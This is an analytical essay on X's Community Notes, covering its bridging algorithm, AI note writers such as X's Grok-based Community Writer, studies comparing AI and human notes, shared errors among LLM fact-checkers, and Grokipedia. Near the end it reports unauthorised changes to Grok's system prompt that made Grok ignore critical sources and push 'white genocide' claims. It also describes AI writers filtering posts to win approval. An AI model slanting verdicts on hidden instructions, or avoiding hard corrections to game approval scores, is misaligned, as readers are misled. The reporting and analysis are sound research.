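A note needs a helpfulness term of at least 0.40 to reach helpful status, according to both Bertani and colleagues and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Auditing the Auditors* also reports that X has changed other details of the scoring over time. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

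Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes as helpful or not helpful. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Everyone's leniency is 0, and the overall mean is 0.30. The example leaves out the penalty on large values.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
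| All raters who find it helpful | 84% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.40 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Result under the old rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Result under bridging | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the formula gives left-leaning raters 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1 and right-leaning raters 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.20, which match the averages in the table. Note A's advantage among left-leaning raters goes into its viewpoint term, so their four-to-one majority does not matter. Even if every left-leaning rater approved, Note A would need approval from at least 40% of right-leaning raters to reach 0.40. The calculation does not use the content of either note, so Note A could be the more accurate of the two.

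### How raters judged AI notes

Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* tested whether an LLM could get this kind of approval from real users. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI note writer proposed 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The comparison uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The researchers told the system to look for sources across the political spectrum, and X labeled the system's notes as AI-written.

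The table shows the average share of helpful ratings per note. The last column gives the AI notes' advantage on the 0-to-1 rating scale, after adjusting for differences among raters and among notes.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Adjusted AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

All three groups rated the AI notes better on average, but the adjustment nearly removes the advantage among right-leaning raters. In another version of the model, a rater's viewpoint $f$ is measured on a continuous scale, and the estimated AI advantage is $0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$. This falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left. If the fitted curve is accurate that far from the centre, strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes.

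The ratings do not show why. The AI notes may have leaned slightly left, or right-leaning raters may have objected to the AI label. The sources could also have affected the ratings. The AI notes cited Reuters and the BBC much more often than the human notes did, while the human notes relied more on posts from X. Someone who distrusts mainstream news could rate a note lower because of its links, even if its wording were neutral.

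The tags that raters can attach to explain their ratings suggest that the AI notes did well on tone and sourcing. Among raters who found fault with a note, 15.4% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for human notes. These critics called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). They were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Even a neutrally worded note can be unfair to an author whose post needed no correction.

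### Why two studies of AI notes disagree

Raters preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes to the human notes, but 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours light regulation of platforms, found the reverse in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026). In X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

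| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one system | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332 on posts where the AI system also wrote a note | 392,451 on any post |
| AI notes that reached helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes that reached helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The human success rate in Li and Bakker is twice that in Purnell, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. People can write notes on any post, including those that few raters will see. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, which attract more attention. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts from those lists. Purnell's human total also includes notes that call a post "not misleading", which AI writers cannot submit. Even if none of those notes could succeed, excluding them would raise Purnell's human rate only to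 about 11%.

Timing held back the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study. Their system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Because the scoring method pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, a late note can miss the threshold even if raters like it. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the success rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for AI and 27.0% for humans. That comparison excludes more than half of the AI notes, so it is also an imperfect test of quality.

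The two studies are therefore compatible. Purnell's figures measure how often AI accounts succeed with the posts they choose, and Li and Bakker's ratings are better evidence of how people judge the notes themselves. Neither study shows that AI writers in general are more accurate than human ones.

Purnell also calculates a success rate among only the notes that raters had clearly accepted or rejected, which is 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. This restriction is meant to exclude notes that too few people rated. But it also excludes some of the clearest failures to appeal across camps, the notes that a filter on X blocked because their support came mostly from one side.

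### Less partisan sources

The sources a note cites also affect its ratings. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 41,128 notes and about 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. The odds of a helpful rating were 2.7 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source as for notes that didn't. This may partly explain the AI notes' success in Purnell's data, where every AI note had a link but only 87.8% of human notes did.

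Solovev and Pröllochs then used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to compare the sources. Raters were about 7% less likely to find a note helpful if it linked to a highly partisan site rather than one with little bias. A writer who wants approval from both camps therefore has some reason to cite Reuters instead of Breitbart, though citing any source at all matters far more.

Left-leaning sources reduced helpfulness by 3.8% and right-leaning ones by 1.5%. Raters may have been harsher on the left, but Media Bias/Fact Check may also have placed the political centre differently than the raters would have. Its ratings covered only about half of the links.

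Raters sometimes favored other sources over the best evidence. Links to professional fact-checkers raised the odds of a helpful rating by about 41%, while links to scientific papers lowered them by about 12%. Papers are harder to read and check, so a rater with little time may prefer a news story about a study to the study itself. An AI writer trained on these ratings could learn the same preference.

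### When agreement is misleading

The notes that are approved seem to be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% of those examined were entirely accurate. Claims about vaccines are relatively easy to check because plenty of good evidence is available, but the result counts against the fear that a crowd will approve popular falsehoods.

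Failure to reach helpful status is much weaker evidence that a note is wrong. According to Fortune (2025), an analysis of 1.76 million notes found that X had left more than 90% of them unpublished. Disagreement is only one cause. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had received fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings for a decision but not enough agreement.

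Agreement between two camps also does not protect against a prejudice they share. If both left- and right-leaning raters believed that the Torvans, the invented minority in the burglary example, commit most of the city's burglaries, they could approve a note that repeated this belief. Torvans make up only 7% of the population, so they could do little to stop it.

A related weakness is that the algorithm places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that, according to X's documentation, this avoids overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones), and X expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Suppose users from two countries disagree about a border clash, and each country has raters at both ends of the line. If one country supplies most of the raters, a note that favours it could appear to have broad support. Newer versions of the code fit some topics separately,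 which may reduce this problem.

Approval from opponents is also less informative if people choose ratings partly to match the result they expect. Since September 2022, X has scored contributors partly on whether their ratings match a note's eventual status, and newcomers need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change and found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received fewer notes relative to other topics.

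Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. Bertani and colleagues found a similar narrowing after the switch to bridging earlier that year, and suggest more hopefully that raters had begun to look beyond their own side. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right, because people who have become more open-minded and people who have learned to predict the majority give much the same ratings. In autumn 2022 the platform also changed owners and began showing notes to the wider public, which could have attracted different raters. However, contributors who had joined before October shifted more than newcomers did, which fits the idea that the new rule changed behaviour.

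Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even when they regularly disagree with the majority. In their tests, this method predicted ratings better than X's. But raters can be consistently wrong, so the proposal protects dissenting raters without establishing whether they are right.

Opponents of a note can also organise votes against it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the story had more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers and then asked them to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though the note might have lost support anyway.

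### Writing for approval

The writer of a correction can win agreement across political camps by claiming less. Suppose a post says that overnight changes in vote totals prove officials rigged an election. The writer could reply that counties update their totals as they process mail ballots. That is true and would offend few people, but a reader could accept it and still believe the election was rigged. Adding that investigators had found no sign of fraud would answer the accusation but might lose the support of one camp.

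Raters do not seem to reward notes for being evasive. In Purnell's data, the most common reason for rating an AI note helpful was that it addressed the claim directly (71.8% of cases). However, the data do not show whether blunter versions of those notes would have passed.

AI writers add to the pressure because their developers can train them for approval. X's own AI writer, which produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026, learned from past ratings what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe several models that filter its work. One predicts whether a post is likely to receive a helpful note, so that the writer can skip unpromising posts. Another predicts whether a draft will succeed. A third monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

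These filters serve a good purpose because volunteers have limited time. The writer received 22% of all ratings while producing more than half of the helpful notes. But a writer with such filters can raise its success rate by avoiding subjects on which the camps disagree, so a high rate alone is not evidence of fairness or skill.

X's rules encourage other developers to be selective too. The platform takes the number of a writer's notes that raters found helpful, subtracts the number they rejected, and divides by the total. An AI writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. An undecided note with fewer than ten ratings does not count against the writer, but a well-sourced election note with hundreds of ratings and no agreement among raters does. A developer who keeps trying to correct divisive claims may therefore lose most of the capacity to correct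 anything else.

### The Los Angeles count

Renée DiResta, who researches online rumours, ran into these limits while building an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a system that watches for requests about US elections and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submission. Evidence was hard to find, partly because many official sites block bots, and accurate, neutrally worded notes could still fail to win raters' approval.

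The clearest example came from the Los Angeles mayoral election, before DiResta built the bot. A right-wing influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press results page, taken while the page was updating, and others treated the changing numbers as evidence that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the accusation. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI systems proposed notes, but none reached helpful status.

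In the worked example, a note stays hidden if fewer than 40% of right-leaning raters approve it, even if every left-leaning rater does. A camp can therefore block the correction of a falsehood if enough of its members believe it or reject the correction out of loyalty. The rule is procedurally neutral, since it applies equally to rumours that the left wants to believe, but its effects will be unequal whenever one side is more united in defending its rumours.

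Despite the Los Angeles case, notes about politics can still win agreement across camps. In Purnell's data, 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects reached helpful status, close to the 18.0% for all AI notes and well above the 5.7% for human notes on politics. But many political notes make easy corrections, such as pointing out that a photograph of a rally is misdated. An accusation that officials stole an election is harder to correct, because accepting the note means trusting the institutions accused of the fraud.

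### Is a trusted correction worth the wait?

Supporters of the consensus rule can answer that an accurate correction does little good if the people who need it dismiss it. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, with Republicans much more likely than Democrats to think so. Despite the failure in Los Angeles, DiResta argues that people who distrust institutions may see a crowd's correction as legitimate when they don't see a professional fact-check that way.

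Suppose 1,000 readers believe a rumour, 800 of them in the camp that it favours and 200 in the other. A correction that both camps trust persuades 60% of each, or 600 people. A correction from a source that the first camp distrusts persuades 10% of that camp and 95% of the other, or 270 people. The trusted correction persuades more than twice as many people, and 480 of the 600 belong to the camp that the rumour had misled most.

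But a trusted correction helps only if it appears. If the source that one camp distrusts can correct every rumour, the consensus rule does more good overall only if it produces a correction for more than 45% of them (270 out of 600). According to a figure cited by Bertani and colleagues, about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note end up displaying one. Many of the others may have needed no correction, so the share for false rumours is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

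Delay reduces the benefit further. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours. A note that takes 12 hours to appear can still be too late on election day.

The defence is therefore strongest where raters can agree quickly and a mistaken label would do serious harm. It is a weak reason to require agreement before any correction can appear. In Los Angeles, X could have displayed the Associated Press's response beneath the posts, clearly attributed, while raters still disagreed about the notes. Some readers would have dismissed it, but others would have learned that the Associated Press, whose screenshot they were looking at, disputed what the posts said about it.

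## How one system's viewpoint can spread

Raters can reject a Community Note, but they can only judge notes that somebody has proposed. In June 2026, a single AI system wrote more than half of the notes that reached helpful status. The way it chose posts and worded notes therefore affected far more readers than any one contributor's choices could.

Amplification means giving a viewpoint more reach or authority than the evidence warrants. Reach is the number of people who encounter a viewpoint, and authority is how settled it looks to them. A corrector that answers only the accusations against one party extends the reach of that party's account. Facebook's 2021 rule on the origin of COVID-19 gave too much authority to one answer to an open question. Showing the Sonoma registrar's explanation to ten million people would not be amplification, because the evidence supported it.

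A system can amplify a viewpoint by four routes:

- Scale: one system handles so many claims that a small slant affects a large share of all corrections.
- Shared errors: services that look separate use the same model, or similar ones, and make the same mistakes.
- Feedback: corrections become evidence or training data for later corrections.
- Configuration: the owner sets the system to favour a view.

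### Many authors or one

Suppose 100 people write corrections, and each is equally likely to lean ten points left or ten points right on some scale of slant. Their leanings mostly cancel out, so the corrections as a whole typically lean by about $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ point. If one system with a ten-point lean wrote all the corrections, nothing would offset its slant, and they would lean by ten points. Human writers can share prejudices, so in practice their slants don't cancel this neatly.

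People already use chatbots to check facts on a large scale. Between March and September 2025, X users tagged Grok in 447,083 posts to request a fact-check of another post, according to Indicator. That is almost four times the number of checked claims that Altuncu and colleagues gathered from 39 fact-checking organisations.

### How X came to write most of the displayed notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. That autumn, Columbia University's Tow Center identified eight AI accounts that wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that one of them, under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, had published 1,143 notes by mid-November and was the most prolific contributor of the period. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight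 AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. According to Indicator at the time, this power lay with "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

In September 2026, X's team published a paper on the Community Writer, the system behind most of the AI notes. *Briefing*, an article DiResta (2026) wrote with Indicator's editors, reported that six accounts running on the system had produced more than 90% of all AI notes that month and 55% of all helpful notes. Until X released the paper and the code, outsiders had no clear way of knowing that the company operated these accounts. The rating form marked the notes as AI-written but did not show whose AI had written them. This matters because Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users. Some raters might have judged the notes differently if they had known they came from X.

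X requires new AI writers to pass a trial. At least 95% of a writer's 50 latest notes must link to a working page, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings and note outcomes, must also predict that raters would find enough of the notes helpful. It assesses whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts began the trial, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

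Accepted writers receive posts in four feeds. The smallest carries about 430 posts a day, each of which several users have asked Community Notes to address. The largest carries about 24,000 and includes posts with a weaker signal, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. Posts also reach it sooner, at a median age of 185 minutes compared with 604 for the smallest. To use the largest feed, a writer must have at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones over the previous 90 days.

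### From a post to a displayed note

The Community Writer first uses what X calls the Notable Post Model to predict whether a post will get a helpful note. The model's inputs are the post's text, its likes, reposts and views, the author's number of followers, and any earlier notes on the author's posts. It drops posts that too few people are likely to see, because a note needs about ten ratings to succeed.

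Two LLMs then research the remaining posts: Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version that X trained further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X, and either can decline to write a note. Each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best.

The drafts then go through several filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with the system's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, to avoid repeating a mistake. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages, for example, to check that a photograph described as old appears in the older source.

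After submission, another model checks the ratings every 60 seconds. It has access to the responses of raters with different viewpoints, and it can delete a note after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. The system may propose a revised version after one hour, and again after three hours, if the note has not succeeded by then.

The table shows what happened to posts in the largest feed between 2 and 29 June 2026.

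| Stage | Posts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17% |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 | 66% |
| Submitted to raters | 8,981 | 12% |
| Given a helpful note | 946 | 11% |

Raters made only the last of these cuts, after the software had set aside more than 670,000 posts. Many of those posts probably needed no correction, but the first filter also removed some that did. The feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote successful notes during the period, and the filter reduced that to 55.8%, so it discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed that people successfully corrected.

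The choice of which posts to correct can introduce slant even if raters are fair. If the system submitted notes on most of one party's false posts and few of the other's, every displayed note could be accurate and supported by raters from both camps, but together the notes would give a wrong impression of how often each party posts falsehoods.

Miller and colleagues do not report selection by party, so their paper neither supports nor rules out a partisan slant. But if one party's supporters defend their rumours more firmly than the other's, filters that predict approval could produce one even without using party as an input.

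### X's defence and the critics' reply

X's main defence is that human raters still decide which notes appear. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, and X applies the same trial, quotas and scoring to it. X has also published the code. Outside developers don't have to use Grok. For example, *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes a writer built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that checks whether the cited page supports each note.

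Miller and colleagues also argue that AI notes add to human work instead of replacing it. The daily number of helpful notes by people and AI systems combined rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note by a person, and 30% had none by an AI system. Miller and colleagues infer from the 42% figure that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some people may have been satisfied with the AI note, but others may never have seen the post or may have given up competing with faster AI systems.

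DiResta answers that equal rules do not give outsiders an equal chance. One obstacle is cost. X's system drafted about 240,000 notes in June, and about 3,600 of them reached helpful status. If each draft cost an outsider five cents, an assumed figure, drafting that many notes would cost $12,000, or about $3.30 per helpful note. X can use its own models and data without paying those prices.

Outsiders also have less access to evidence. Election officials sometimes answer a rumour only in a post on Facebook or X. When DiResta built an AI note writer for the midterms, it could not reliably retrieve such posts, and reading those on X would have required paying for X's data or Grok. The system often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker had published the same information elsewhere. Limited access to posts on X is a real disadvantage because they are among the most frequently cited sources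 in Community Notes.

X's third advantage is speed. Its accounts proposed the first note about 90% of the time on posts that another AI writer also covered, according to DiResta's analysis. Early notes have more time to collect ratings. Writers with a good record then get access to the larger and faster feeds, which makes it easier to be early again.

X's share also partly reflects the quality of its notes. In June, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be rated helpful as those from everyone else, though many of those other writers contribute only occasionally. By DiResta's count, which includes deleted notes, about 9% of X's AI notes reached helpful status. That rate was similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. An outsider could therefore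 write notes as good as X's and still have little influence on what readers see.

Human raters can keep any of X's notes off the platform, which is a stronger check than Grok's replies receive. But X sets the quotas, designs the feeds and trains the model used to decide which newcomers may take part. It also runs the largest competitor under those rules. Even if the rules are all fair, other writers depend on X not to change them in its own favour.

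### Five checkers and one model

A viewpoint can also spread through services with different names and owners if they use the same underlying model. Suppose five fact-checking services are each wrong about 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong about the same claim is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086.$$

If five services each err independently on 10% of claims, a majority is wrong on about 0.9% of them. If all five use one model and return its verdict unchanged, they are all wrong on the same 10%. In an intermediate case, half of each service's errors come from claims that mislead all five, and the rest are independent.

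| How the services make errors | Each service wrong | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Half shared, half independent | 10% | 5.1% | 5% |
| One model behind all five | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Testing each service alone would give the same result in all three rows, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss the problem.

Agreement between services that use the same model is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true, and each service is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike. One "false" verdict makes the odds nine to one that the claim is false. Five independent verdicts would make them $9^5$, or about 59,000 to one, but five copies of one verdict leave them at nine to one. A reader who treats the copies as independent amplifies the model's opinion, because repetition gives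 it more authority without adding evidence.

People who post accurate information are harmed most when correction services share a model. If the services are independent and one wrongly labels a post, the others will probably disagree, and the writer can use that disagreement in an appeal. If they all use the same model, the post will be wrongly labelled on every service.

Researchers call this dependence on a single system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many decision-makers, such as employers or lenders, adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. The five services can show a similar effect. If all five switched to a new model that was wrong only 8% of the time, each would become more accurate, but the majority's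 error rate would rise from 0.9% to 8%.

### How independent are different models?

Models from different companies fall somewhere between the independent and identical cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLMs that judge other systems' outputs make the same errors. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$, the effective number is

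$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9(0.21)} \approx 3.5.$$

As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, or about 4.8, so an operator that kept adding judges with the same average correlation would never get the equivalent of five independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a lower figure of about 2.2 effective votes from nine LLM judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

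*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, though some of this agreement would arise by chance because a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but an operator would not know in advance which model would do best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting was a poor way to find the correct answers that some models had.

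The models may make similar errors because developers train them on much of the same internet text and refine them with similar kinds of human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that these factors and similar architecture may explain correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for correctors, which more often deal with events that have already happened. When an unlikely event happens, even good, independent forecasters will all have put its probability too low.

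*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on true-or-false questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent and every question were equally hard. If both were instead right 98% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 62% on a hard half, they would agree on about 74%, with their errors still independent within each half.

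Why models share an error matters little to a reader who wants a second opinion, but more to an operator looking for a remedy. A differently trained model could help if the others learned the same mistake, but adding a sixth model will not help when nobody has published the evidence, as in the first hours of the Sonoma rumour.

Evidence on how similarly AI models check facts is mixed. Models from three companies all accepted the fake Ryanair cabin window in Full Fact's test, but the five models that Lenz tested all agreed on only 37% of claims. Using more varied models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on model multiplicity, the finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that reach conflicting results in individual cases. An operator could therefore choose a second checker that is as accurate as the first but makes different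 errors.

### When corrections become evidence

Feedback can make a viewpoint look stronger without any new evidence. Suppose a chatbot wrongly states that a factory fire was arson, and three websites repeat the answer. The next corrector checking the claim may find four pages that support arson and one that reports an electrical fault. Unless it traces the four pages to their origin, it will treat a single mistake as four separate pieces of evidence.

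The Community Writer's training creates a less obvious feedback loop. Its Notable Post Model learns from posts that did or did not receive helpful notes, whoever wrote the notes, so the system's own choices affect the examples it learns from.

Suppose such a system receives equal numbers of posts about two subjects and submits 200 notes per round, starting with 100 on each subject. Raters always approve 20% of notes on the first subject and 10% on the second. After each round, the system divides its next 200 notes between the subjects in proportion to the number of notes approved on each in that round.

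| Round | Notes on each subject | Successful notes | Ratio of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 100 | 20 and 10 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 133 and 67 | 27 and 7 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 160 and 40 | 32 and 4 | 8 to 1 |

Raters' opinions never change, but the second subject soon gets almost no corrections because the system wrongly treats its own low output on that subject as a sign of low demand.

X's design limits this effect in two ways. Human contributors and other AI writers can work on any subject, and their successes also enter the training data. X also turns off the Notable Post Model for the smallest feed, so that model doesn't filter posts that many users have asked about. However, the filter that compares drafts with recent successes and failures uses only the Community Writer's own notes as examples, because X releases everyone else's results after a 48-hour delay.

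The loop can affect individual authors too. One input to the Notable Post Model is the notes an author has already received. If training leads it to predict more notes for authors who have had them before, it will send more of their posts for checking. That may be a sensible way to find repeat offenders, but it would also put an honest author under more scrutiny after a mistaken note.

### An encyclopedia written by one model

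A model's output can also become evidence through reference works. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, launched in October 2025. By March 2026, other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to research by DiResta and a colleague. The studies of Grokipedia examine its articles, not corrections, but a correction system that retrieves those articles could pass on their slant.

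*What did Elon change* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that more than half of Grokipedia's articles at launch were adapted from Wikipedia's. It also found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Ratings from outside researchers showed a similar decline in source quality, which matters because critics of Wikipedia may give little weight to its own standards.

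*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. A classifier estimated whether each sentence sounded as if its author supported conservatives or liberals. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had biographies with a more conservative tone, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The classifier could not reliably distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions, so Grokipedia's biographies may simply contain more about those positions.

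Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism by Grokipedia's owner, Elon Musk. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 showed no significant extra shift compared with Republicans in similar races. With only 27 such politicians, the test could have missed a small effect.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four LLMs to judge articles on 1,394 politicians from many countries. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased for or against their subject. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The four models may share errors, but Grok's agreement makes it harder to attribute the result to rival companies' models being biased against Grokipedia.

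### Changes to Grok's instructions

Every automated correction system follows instructions, many of which are harmless. For example, an instruction to prefer certified election results to anonymous posts favours one kind of source, but it does so because that source is more reliable. Instructions amplify a viewpoint when the owner's preference leads the system to give it more weight than the evidence supports.

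Grok's history shows how easily a change of instructions can affect a public fact-checker. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An executive at xAI, Grok's developer, said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and said it would publish its system prompts from then on.

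By July 2025, Grok's published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line after Grok posted antisemitic messages, though other instructions may have contributed to those messages.

xAI disowned the February and May changes, so they are weak evidence about what Musk wanted, but stronger evidence that one person with access to a prompt could change what a very large audience read. The July line was the company's own, and it shows how hard it is to judge an instruction by its wording alone, since a demand for well-substantiated claims sounds reasonable.

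Musk has also called Grok's sourcing "terrible" and promised an overhaul, according to Social Media Today. An owner can change a model's verdicts by deciding which outlets it relies on, without telling it what to conclude. The complaint also suggests that Grok was giving answers Musk disliked, so his control over it was far from complete.

Users noticed the February instruction because it appeared in Grok's output, and the May change because the replies were so strange. If an owner quietly ranked a few outlets lower, each answer could still look normal. Outsiders would have to compare many answers from before and after the change to detect it.

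### What partisan chatbots do to readers' trust

Readers might protect themselves by discounting corrections from a source whose politics they distrust. The experiment by He and colleagues tested this with 705 people in the United States and two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One chatbot searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same for the right. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible.

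Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half of the headlines were false, and equal numbers favoured each party. After asking a chatbot about each headline, participants rated the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one. The researchers did not tell participants the chatbots' politics but listed examples of the outlets each one used.

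| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Participants did not reliably notice the errors, even though they could see the sources and ask unlimited questions.

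Seeing the chatbot as politically distant did little to reduce its influence. People lowered their trust in false headlines by similar amounts whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their politics. The clearest exception came in the first study, where a correct verdict on a true headline that favoured the other side raised trust less if the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant.

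These results are encouraging when a corrector is accurate, because people can learn from it even if they dislike its politics. But if its owner configures it badly, those people may believe its mistakes too.

The experiment is a mild test of that danger. Both chatbots were usually right because they consulted fact-checkers. The left-leaning one correctly identified 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. The researchers also did not assign the wrong verdicts at random. The chatbots probably erred on harder headlines, where participants may have been easier to persuade.

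Renault and colleagues, by contrast, found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew the source. The chatbots that He and colleagues built had no famous brand or owner. Readers may pay more attention to what they already think of Grok and Musk than to signs of slant in a particular answer.

### Would competing correctors help?

Competition could limit the influence of any one owner. Suppose two correctors are each right on 90% of claims and make their errors independently. Over 1,000 claims, both are right on 810, both are wrong on ten, and they disagree on 180. Someone who uses only one of them gets 100 wrong verdicts and cannot tell which they are, while comparing both reduces the undetected errors to ten and leaves 180 disagreements to check.

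The benefit depends on people comparing the correctors' verdicts. If each party's supporters use only their favourite corrector, each group still gets 100 wrong verdicts, and the two groups get opposite answers on 180 claims. Competition would then replace shared errors with disputes between the parties.

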